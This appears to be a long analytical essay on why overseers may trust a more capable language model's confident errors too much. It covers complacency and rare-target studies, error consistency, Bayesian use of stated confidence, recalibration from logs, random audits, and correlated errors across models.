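Overseers have fewer occasions to lose trust in a more capable model. Suppose an overseer finds out whether 20 of a model's confident answers are right. If the model's confident answers are wrong 20% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is about 1%. That chance rises to 36% if the error rate is 5%, and to 82% if it is 1%. Many overseers of a very reliable model will therefore never have seen it make a confident error. Their trust may be justified on familiar work but not on harder work. Users may also assume that a model that knows more is better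 calibrated, just as students wrongly assumed that experts were.

### The same confidence from a more accurate model

To test whether capability itself makes people trust confident errors more, an experiment would have to vary a model's accuracy while keeping its stated confidence the same. None of the language model experiments described here does this, and we found no others that do. Experiments on simpler prediction models offer some evidence.

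Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked people recruited online to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. People made their own prediction, saw a model's prediction and confidence, and then made a final choice. The researchers separately varied the model's confidence, its stated accuracy, and the accuracy people observed over a block of 20 cases.

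In an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, people thought a model's predictions were more likely to be right when the model's confidence was higher. Before people saw how the model performed, confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in this belief and reported accuracy for about 2%, according to the published effect sizes. But confidence had no reliable effect on whether people followed the predictions or how much they said they trusted the model. Reported and observed accuracy affected both. An earlier experiment, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), also found that both kinds of accuracy affect trust.

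People will therefore follow a model more when they believe it is more accurate, even if it sounds no more confident. That is usually sensible, but a stronger model's reputation could also make people less likely to catch the errors it still makes. This effect differs from premise 2, which concerns how people treat the confidence itself.

High confidence doesn't always make people trust an inaccurate model. Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure about that?*, had people classify images with the help of models that varied in accuracy and confidence. In most cases, people trusted the confident but inaccurate models less, took longer to decide with them, and performed worse.

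Researchers could run the missing test by giving two groups identical answers from a language model, telling one group that the model gets 95% of such questions right and the other that it gets 75% right. If the first group accepted more of the wrong answers, the model's reputation would be the cause. Giving two more groups the same accuracy figure, but answers worded with different levels of confidence, would show how much the confidence adds. The researchers would have to withhold feedback until the end, because at least one group would have been given a false accuracy figure and would soon notice if it saw which answers were right.

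## Whether overseers still catch the errors, and what gets through

Premise 3 is that overseers catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors because they trust its confidence too much. An overseer can miss an error by not checking the answer, by checking it without expecting to find a mistake, or by checking carefully without knowing enough to see what is wrong. A model's confidence mainly affects whether the overseer checks. But errors that are rare or hard to recognise could get past an overseer even if the model never stated how confident it was.

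### Errors nobody looks for

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warned that if AI is accurate often enough, people might stop checking its facts. Psychologists who study automation have worried about this for decades. They use "complacency" to mean the tendency to watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a long time.

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people supervise an automated system for 40 minutes while it monitored three search feeds. The system made only two mistakes, failing to flag one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34% of participants noticed the missed target, while 67% noticed the false alarm. Participants' trust in the system rose when they overlooked its mistakes and fell when they noticed them, so an undetected error can look like more evidence that the system is reliable.

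Omissions are probably harder to notice in a language model's work too. An analyst can look up a lawsuit mentioned in a model's summary of a filing, but would have to read the whole filing to find one the summary left out.

That experiment had no less reliable system for comparison, so it can't show that near-perfect reliability made people careless. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) did vary reliability in an earlier experiment, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, in which 96 people monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. People detected about the same share of failures on each display, which counts against premise 3. But they also divided their attention about equally between the displays, so they may have formed one impression of the whole system. An overseer who works with a single model might still relax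 more as it improves. Detection got worse when people had more work, which could matter to an overseer whose model produces more answers every month.

Better models also take over more of the work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the "lumberjack effect", so called because the taller a tree is, the farther it falls. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments had found that when the machine did more, people and machines together usually performed better (an average rank correlation of +0.51), but people performed worse if the machine broke down and they had to take over (−0.34). The harm was greatest when the machine chose what to do as well as analysing information.

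Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this trade-off among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find it. Its defenders replied that the simulation and its measures were too limited to support that conclusion. The trade-off is well supported in laboratory tasks, mostly with students, but its importance for professionals is disputed. It also concerns how well people take over a failed task, not whether they notice that a finished answer is wrong.

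### Errors that have become rare

People who do look can still miss things they rarely find. In a simulated baggage-screening task, people missed four times the proportion of targets when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer. Of the calibrated models in the earlier example, Model A was wrong in 25% of its answers and Model C in about 5%, so an overseer who moved from A to C would find errors much less often.

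Even trained experts miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested experts who read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The experts missed 30% of the cancers during clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Because the cancers were the same, the difference can't be due to rare cancers being harder to see.

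The effect can be larger when a particular kind of target is extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who is good at spotting a model's usual mistakes might likewise often miss one they have never seen.

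Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and regularly asked them whether their minds had wandered. People missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions another explanation, that people get used to pressing the "absent" button and sometimes press it too soon. In one experiment, people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last response. An overseer who can go back to an earlier answer may therefore do better than these experiments suggest.

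Making people search more carefully has proved difficult. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review several failed attempts, including making people wait before they respond and showing them which parts of the display they haven't looked at. They tested a more promising method on 102 students. They added 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary displays. At least half of the added displays contained a target, compared with 10% of the ordinary ones. The students found more targets in the ordinary displays, with no significant increase in false alarms.

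Later experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that the method works by making targets seem more common, and it helps mainly with targets that resemble the added ones. A firm could try this by planting known mistakes among a model's answers, but the planted mistakes would have to resemble the model's real ones. All these experiments involved looking for objects in images, so the results may not apply to reading a financial argument.

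### Errors the overseer can't recognise

An overseer can give every answer full attention and still accept a wrong one. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and did practical tasks such as rewriting a schedule. The researchers classified each response as correct, incorrect or "avoidant", which covered refusals and text that didn't answer the question.

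Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But the instruction-trained models avoided far fewer questions than models without that training, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Plausible wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant responses. Zhou and colleagues measured this shift partly by the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. Like the hallucination rate, that share can rise simply because a model gets more questions right. Here, though, the instruction-trained models also gave more wrong answers as a percentage of all responses.

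The researchers then asked people to judge whether model responses were correct. People often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognized as hard. They reliably caught errors only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. According to Futurism, participants misjudged the responses 10% to 40% of the time.

Most of the participants weren't experts, and an accountant would probably catch more errors in a set of accounts than they would. The main results also group people's mistakes by question difficulty, not by model, so they don't show whether people caught fewer of GPT-4's errors than GPT-3's. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that when a model replaces an obvious non-answer with a plausible wrong answer, the overseer needs to know something about the subject to notice the problem.

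The loss of avoidant responses also resulted from how companies trained their models at the time. Zhou and colleagues did not test models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning, and some recent models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, decline to answer far more often.

No study cited here gave people work from successive 2025 and 2026 models and counted how many errors the reviewers caught. If people do miss more errors in newer models' work, such a study would need two parts to show why. In one, reviewers would see equal numbers of errors from an older and a newer model, so any difference in the share they caught would come from the errors themselves. In the other, errors would appear as often as each model really makes them, which would add the effect of how rare the errors are.

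### Errors that change from run to run

An overseer who has worked with a model for months may know which mistakes it tends to make. For example, an analyst who notices that a model often confuses fiscal years with calendar years can check every date. This knowledge helps only if the model keeps making the same kind of mistake.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are, in research for an Anthropic fellowship programme. They typically ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

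error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define "error incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time and close to 1 if its errors are occasional random slips.

Their main results use a logarithmic version of this formula, but they found similar patterns with squared error, which is easier to work out by hand. Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. If a model is wrong half the time, its average answer puts 0.5 on each option, instead of 1 on the right one and 0 on the wrong one. Its bias² is therefore 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. The same method gives the rest of the table.

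| How often the model is wrong | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 50% of runs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Every run | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |

Hägele and colleagues gave general knowledge questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were generally more accurate, and on easy questions their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as random as the smaller models', and possibly more so, although this trend was noisy.

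The clearest result was that errors were more random on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. This held for every model the researchers tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Even among attempts at the same question, errors were more random in the longer ones, though accuracy was similar.

These results don't mean that larger models are more erratic overall. In the table, a model that improves from being wrong in 50% of runs to 10% has much higher incoherence but less variance. This arithmetic may explain some of the results on hard questions, but it can't explain all of them, because on easy questions the errors became less random as accuracy improved.

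Still, if a stronger model's errors on hard work are mostly random, the overseer can learn little from its past mistakes about where to look for the next one. Running the model again is more useful. Suppose a model answers a question wrong in 10% of runs, and the analyst gets a wrong answer. A second run will give the right answer 90% of the time, and the disagreement will alert the analyst. Taking the most common answer from five runs would reduce the chance of error from 10% to about 1%.

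Repetition can't expose an error that the model makes every time, and taking the majority answer can raise the error rate when the wrong answer is the most common one. If the model is wrong in 60% of its runs, a majority vote among five will be wrong 68% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found the same limit when they averaged o4-mini's answers to graduate-level science questions. Variance fell in proportion to the number of runs averaged, but bias did not change. They also note that repetition is often impractical for agents, which can't always undo their actions.

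The medical study *Beyond accuracy* ran 12 models three times each on an educational assessment task. Several models that did excellently in one run failed completely in another, which a single run would have hidden. Another medical study, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Asking a second company's model would not have exposed those errors. To catch them, an overseer would have had to know the answer or consult a source other than a language model.

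### How many errors get through

The first step in testing premise 4 is to count the errors that get past the overseer:

errors that get through = errors made × share missed

Suppose the overseer catches 60% of model A's errors, 20% of model B's, and none of model C's, which is the worst case.

| Per 1,000 answers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 250 | 130 | 49 |
| Share caught | 60% | 20% | 0% |
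| Errors that get through | 100 | 104 | 49 |

B makes about half as many errors as A, but slightly more of B's errors get through. This happens only if the overseer catches a far smaller share of B's errors than of A's. If the overseer caught more than 23% of B's errors, fewer than 100 would get through, and B would be the safer model.

The result also depends on what share of A's errors the overseer caught. If it was less than 48%, more than 130 errors were getting through, so switching to B would be an improvement even if nobody checked it. Unchecked, C is better than A unless the overseer was catching more than 80%. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible where human checking used to work well.

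A stronger model lets more errors through only if the share missed grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. From A to B, errors fall by a factor of 1.9 and the share missed doubles, so more get through. The rare-target experiments don't show this increase. In the baggage-screening task, the share missed rose fourfold, but targets became fifty times rarer. If people had missed 10% of the common targets and 40% of the rare ones, they would have missed 50 targets in 1,000 bags when targets were common and 4 when they were rare.

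Overconfidence makes the comparison less favourable to the stronger model. The overconfident version of B described earlier makes 220 errors instead of 130. If the overseer still catches only 20% of them, 176 get through, compared with 100 for A. The overseer would have to catch 55% to match A.

### When each error costs more

Counting errors is enough only if each one does the same harm. When the costs differ, the comparison becomes

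harm = errors made × share missed × average cost of a missed error

Model C lets through at most 49 errors, compared with A's 100. It therefore does more harm only if each missed error costs more than 100/49, or about twice as much. If the overseer catches some of C's errors, the break-even point is higher:

| Share of C's errors caught | Errors that get through | Cost per error, relative to A's, at which the harm is equal |
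|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49 | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 39 | 2.6 times |
| 40% | 29 | 3.4 times |
| 60% | 20 | 5.1 times |

A firm could easily pass these levels. If it used A to summarise filings but now uses C to value companies it might buy, a missed error could cost hundreds of times as much. A missed error can also do more harm when the work stays the same, as in the epidemic forecasts where stronger models overshot by more when growth stopped. None of the studies cited here measured what missed errors cost, so they can't show how often real firms pass the break-even point.

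Models are also likely to make more errors on harder work. C is wrong on 4.9% of the old questions. If it is wrong on 15% of the new ones and the overseer catches 20% of those errors, 120 errors per 1,000 answers get through, and C does more harm than A even if each error is no more harmful than before.

However, a larger task often replaces many smaller ones, so the firm shouldn't compare 1,000 valuations with 1,000 short answers. Suppose one valuation takes the place of 20 separate questions, and the week's 1,000 answers become 50 valuations. Each valuation has 20 steps, and C gets any given step wrong 4.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake in a valuation is

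1 − 0.951²⁰ = 0.63

so about 32 of the 50 valuations would contain a mistake. If any mistake spoils the whole valuation, and a spoiled valuation does as much harm as 20 wrong answers, the total harm with no checking equals that of about 634 wrong answers. With A, the harm was equal to 100. The overseer would have to catch about 84% of the spoiled valuations to bring the harm down to the old level.

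That calculation assumes that C never corrects itself. If C fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes along the way, fewer than 5 of the 50 valuations would be spoiled. The harm would then equal about 94 wrong answers, slightly less than with A, even if nobody checked the valuations. When a firm gives a model longer tasks, the harm that gets through can therefore depend as much on how well the model corrects its own mistakes as on how many the overseer catches.

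## How much weight to give a strong model's confidence

An overseer who reads an answer marked "99%" has two separate reasons to believe it. One is the model's record, meaning how often it has been right on this kind of task. The other is whatever the "99%" adds about this particular answer. Bayes' rule keeps the two apart:

odds that the answer is right = odds from the record × likelihood ratio

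If a model has been right 90% of the time, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio for a given level of confidence is how many times more often that level appears when the model is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time, and claims near-certainty on 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A claim of near-certainty then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19 (the likelihood ratio). This raises the odds from 9:1 to 10.7:1, and the chance that the answer is right from 90% to 91.4%. Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time, and claims near-certainty on 60% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 4, so the same claim raises the odds from 1.5:1 to 6:1, and the chance from 60% to 85.7%.

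| Per 1,000 answers | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certain and right | 855 | 360 |
| Near-certain and wrong | 80 | 60 |
| Doubtful and right | 45 | 240 |
| Doubtful and wrong | 20 | 340 |
| Chance of being right, if near-certain | 91.4% | 85.7% |
| Chance of being right, if doubtful | 69.2% | 41.4% |

The strong model's near-certain answers are still more likely to be right, but almost all of the reason to trust them is the model's record. Its doubt is much more informative than its certainty. When it sounds doubtful, the odds that its answer is right fall to a quarter of what they were (0.05/0.20), which lowers the chance of being right from 90% to 69%. But the strong model rarely sounds doubtful, so a filter that sends only doubtful answers to the overseer would miss 80 of its 100 errors.

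Some real models' confidence is even less informative. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of a set of science questions right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Lee's age-guessing task, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, like GPT-4o, were slightly more confident when they were wrong, so checking their least confident answers first would have been worse than checking at random. Lee concludes that stated confidence was a much better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

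Filters based on internal probabilities also miss confident errors. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained six small open models to reply "I'm not sure" when they had given their own answers low probability. This made their remaining answers more reliable. But on 36% of all test items, the models' answers were wrong and had probabilities too high for the filter to flag.

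### When a check is worth its price

An overseer should check an answer when

chance of error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > price of the check

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error wastes 100 minutes. The strong model's near-certain answers are wrong 8.6% of the time, so checking one saves an average of 0.086 × 0.8 × 100, or about 6.9 minutes. That is longer than the check takes, so even these answers are worth checking. If an error wastes only 50 minutes, the check saves about 3.4 minutes and isn't worth doing.

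An overseer who took "99%" literally would expect each five-minute check to save only 0.8 minutes, so they would check none of the 935 near-certain answers. The 80 errors among those answers would waste 8,000 minutes. Checking all 935 answers would take 4,675 minutes and save 6,400.

Under the rule, the strong model's confidence should have little effect on the decision to check. An overseer who knew only the model's 90% accuracy would check whenever an error would waste more than 62.5 minutes. If the model is nearly certain of an answer, that threshold rises to 73 minutes, so this confidence changes the decision only for errors that would waste between 62.5 and 73 minutes. For the weak model, near-certainty raises the threshold from 16 minutes to 44.

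A low catch rate can make checking not worth the time, even though the answer is no safer. If the overseer catches only half of the errors and each error wastes 100 minutes, checking a near-certain answer saves 4.3 minutes on average, which is less time than the check takes. The overseer then needs a better way to check, or a reason to use the answer despite the risk. The rule also leaves out the harm done when a check leads the overseer to reject a right answer.

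### Recalibration from a log

The overseer can estimate the 91.4% directly from a log of past answers. For each answer, the log should include the model's version, the type of task, the stated confidence and, once known, whether the answer was right. If 855 of 935 answers marked "99%" were right, the overseer recalibrates by reading the next "99%" as 91.4%.

When a model uses many confidence levels, each one may have too few past answers to give a reliable figure. A common solution is Platt scaling, which fits one curve to all of them:

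recalibrated confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αz + β))

Here z is the natural logarithm of the odds implied by the stated confidence, and α and β are numbers fitted to the logged data. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, a stated 99% becomes 91% and a stated 90% becomes 75%. Temperature scaling omits β, so it can't turn a stated confidence above 50% into one below 50%. It therefore can't fully correct a model that claims 90% and is right 30% of the time. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a small Llama model with an ECE of 57 points on factual questions. Temperature scaling reduced it to 30 points and Platt scaling to less than 1.

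A small log can be enough for recalibration. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found that Platt scaling needed about 20 labelled items per group to cut calibration error by more than a third, while averaging within confidence bands needed about 40. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports large improvements on mathematics questions with 50 labelled examples, although it recalibrated internal probabilities, which overseers seldom see.

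Recalibration brings a model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but doesn't make that confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) recalibrated the probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to its own answers being true. The model's Brier score on TriviaQA improved from 0.314 to 0.189, but its AUROC, which measures that separation, stayed at 0.779. After recalibration, a model like Gemma3-12B, with an AUROC near the chance level of 0.5, would have about 89% confidence in every answer.

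Each model needs its own log. If the overseer pooled 1,000 answers from each of the two models in the example, doubtful answers would appear right 44% of the time. That is close to the true rate for the weak model (41%) but far too low for the strong one (69%). Tasks need separate logs for the same reason, but dividing the data too finely leaves too few answers in each group.

### Random audits of confident answers

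An overseer who checks only the answers that look suspicious can't learn how often confident answers are wrong, so the overseer also has to check a random sample of the confident ones. These audits provide the kind of regular feedback that weather forecasters get and most doctors don't.

Showing that errors are rare takes many checks. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 checks, that chance is 4.9%. An overseer who finds no errors in 300 checks can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without an error.

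An analyst who can make 100 checks a week and sets aside 20 for random audits would need 15 weeks to complete 300 audits of one model on one task. The audits must also be thorough. If they catch only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 audits supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 1.25%.

How many thorough checks the overseer needs depends on how much time an error wastes. If each error wastes 100 minutes, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 5/(0.8 × 100), or 6.25%, and 47 thorough checks that find no errors are enough to support a rate that low. If each error wastes 5,000 minutes, the threshold is 0.125%, and the overseer needs about 2,400 such checks.

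An audit that finds errors can still leave the decision unclear. Suppose 26 of 300 near-certain answers are wrong, about as many as the strong model would produce. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 12%, so the overseer can't quite rule out a rate below the 6.25% threshold. The best estimate, 8.7%, is still a good enough reason to keep checking.

### When records go stale

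The most serious objection to relying on a model's record is that the model may have changed since the record was made. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that providers update models without changing their names. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared verdicts from old and new versions of models used as judges. Changing the version reversed more verdicts than rerunning the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

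Overseers can keep a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the model's version or settings change, and pausing if the model's reliability has clearly fallen. *RADE* (2026) would add a fresh set that reflects changes in the work. The fixed set lets overseers compare versions, while the fresh one can reveal problems that the old questions don't cover. Because a provider may change the model without telling anyone, overseers should also rerun the fixed set on a schedule.

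Calibration can also change within a conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) asked three models for their confidence over five turns. Calibration error rose significantly in two of them. The models didn't generally become more confident, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident. A model's record on single questions may therefore be a poor guide to its calibration by the fifth turn of a conversation.

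Changing the task can damage a recalibration more than changing the model version. Terven's team fitted their recalibration on TriviaQA and used it to release only answers with an estimated chance of being right above 65%. On new TriviaQA questions, the automatic grader marked 23% of the released answers wrong, within the 35% that the cutoff allows. On NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions, it marked 63% of them wrong. Under the study's scoring rule, answering none of the NQ-Open questions would have scored better.

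It helps to consider the model's record separately from the likelihood ratio of its confidence. Suppose the strong model moves to harder work, where a small audit suggests it is right 60% of the time. If its likelihood ratio is still 1.19, a near-certain answer has a 64% chance of being right, compared with 91% in the old log. The ratio could change too, but its old value was so close to 1 that the overseer loses little by ignoring the model's confidence until there is a new log.

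### Answers that are hard to score

Someone also has to decide which answers in a log were right, and overseers are least able to judge the hardest ones. A record built from easier questions can make a model look much more reliable than it is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the laws that models cited were the right ones. The two scores aren't on the same scale, but a lawyer who had audited only multiple-choice answers would have expected the written answers to be far more accurate.

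The multiple-choice results ranked the models in nearly the same order as the written answers did (rank correlation 0.94), so they were still useful for choosing a model, but they were a poor guide to how much a lawyer should trust the chosen model.

Even simple answers are easy to misgrade. Terven and colleagues had a person, assisted by ChatGPT, review 150 responses that software had graded by matching them against lists of accepted answers. The software had marked 40 correct answers wrong. A log with the same fault would understate a model's reliability, while an overseer who accepts plausible mistakes would overstate it.

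Overseers can score parts of an answer they can't judge as a whole. A lawyer can check that a cited law exists and applies to the case, and an analyst can check the figures in a valuation against the filing. For the rest, a firm can pay specialists to examine a small random sample, or wait for the outcome. When none of this is possible, nobody knows the model's likelihood ratio on that work, so its stated confidence shouldn't justify skipping other precautions.

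### Asking the model again

Because logs take so much work, overseers may prefer a signal that needs no labelled answers. They could run the model several times and trust the answers most runs agree on, although this can't expose errors the model makes every time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement between repeated runs of a model predicts a correct answer on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. The main experiment ran three sizes of GPT-4.1, each 50 times per question, and a smaller one ran three Claude models, each 10 times per question, on 48 questions. The table covers the two larger models from each family and counts an answer as "high-agreement" if at least 80% of the runs gave it. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the first two columns.

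| | Questions the majority got right | High-agreement answers that were wrong | Likelihood ratio of high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 48% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 36% | 1.3 |

In each pair, the larger model agreed with itself more often, but its agreement was weaker evidence that the answer was correct. GPT-4.1's ratio is almost the same as the invented strong model's. But the larger models weren't more accurate on these questions, so the comparison shows the effect of consistency, not capability. The Claude sample is also small, and Ding notes that some answer keys may be wrong.

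Part of the agreement between runs came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of questions. Changing the order from run to run is therefore an easy way to make agreement more informative.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeat. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. In Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A detection method based on agreement between runs worked well on the other errors (AUROC 0.82 to 0.92) but was often worse than guessing on self-consistent ones (0.36 to 0.54).

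A detector that reads a model's internal activity can identify errors better than checking whether repeated runs agree. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), such a detector had an AUROC of 0.95 for a small Qwen model's errors, compared with 0.82 for agreement between five runs. But people who use closed models have no access to that activity.

### Asking a second model

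A second model can catch a consistent error if it doesn't make the same one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how low a probability it assigned to the words. On MMLU, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones, even among the 5% of answers where the first model seemed least uncertain.

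Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve the same problems independently. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all four agreed on 85% of the answers, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Liu found that the shared errors on GPQA often came from a convention or rule of thumb that all four models applied, such as giving a quantity in its usual textbook unit.

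How much a second opinion is worth depends on how often the models are wrong together. If each is wrong with probability q, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time, and whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%, so the second model is wrong 55% of the time when the first is. The second model's agreement then multiplies the odds that the first is right by only 1.7, instead of 9, and an answer they agree on has a 94% chance of being right, instead of nearly 99%.

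Correlations this high do occur among leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges decide which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

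n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

These three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten weaker judges had a correlation of only 0.21 but were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

Choosing a model from another company may not help much. In the same study, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between leading and weak models (0.07), but adding weak models to the vote didn't make it more accurate than a vote of the three leading models. A weaker model's disagreement may be more useful as a reason to check an answer than as a vote on the answer.

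Other studies find that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than expected by chance in all three of its datasets.

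In *ClinEdge* (2026), a majority of seven AI systems chose the same wrong option in 9 of 11 multiple-choice medical cases. The cases come from a benchmark of unusual patients on whom leading models fail, so they can't show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

An overseer may be able to choose a second model that shares fewer of the first one's errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar the text of 38 models was by how much better two models' outputs compress together than separately, since shared patterns make text easier to compress. After a correction for chance, the least similar pairs shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs. The link was weak for individual pairs, so comparing two models' errors on questions with known answers is a safer test.

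Even a second model with highly correlated errors can save checking time. Suppose it reviews the strong model's 935 near-certain answers, with the same error rate and correlation as in the example above. It would disagree with about 43 of the 855 right answers and 36 of the 80 wrong ones. Checking those 79 answers takes about 395 minutes and catches about 29 errors. If each error wastes 100 minutes, the net saving is about 2,500 minutes, compared with about 1,700 for checking all 935. The answers the models agree on are wrong 5.1% of the time, which is below the 6.25% threshold for checking.

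If each error wastes 1,000 minutes, the overseer should check all 935, because 44 errors remain among the answers on which the models agree. There could be more, since the calculation assumes that the models share confident errors no more often than doubtful ones. In Ding's data, when GPT-4.1 shared a wrong answer with a Claude model, both usually gave it consistently. The overseer's random audits should therefore include answers on which the two models agree.
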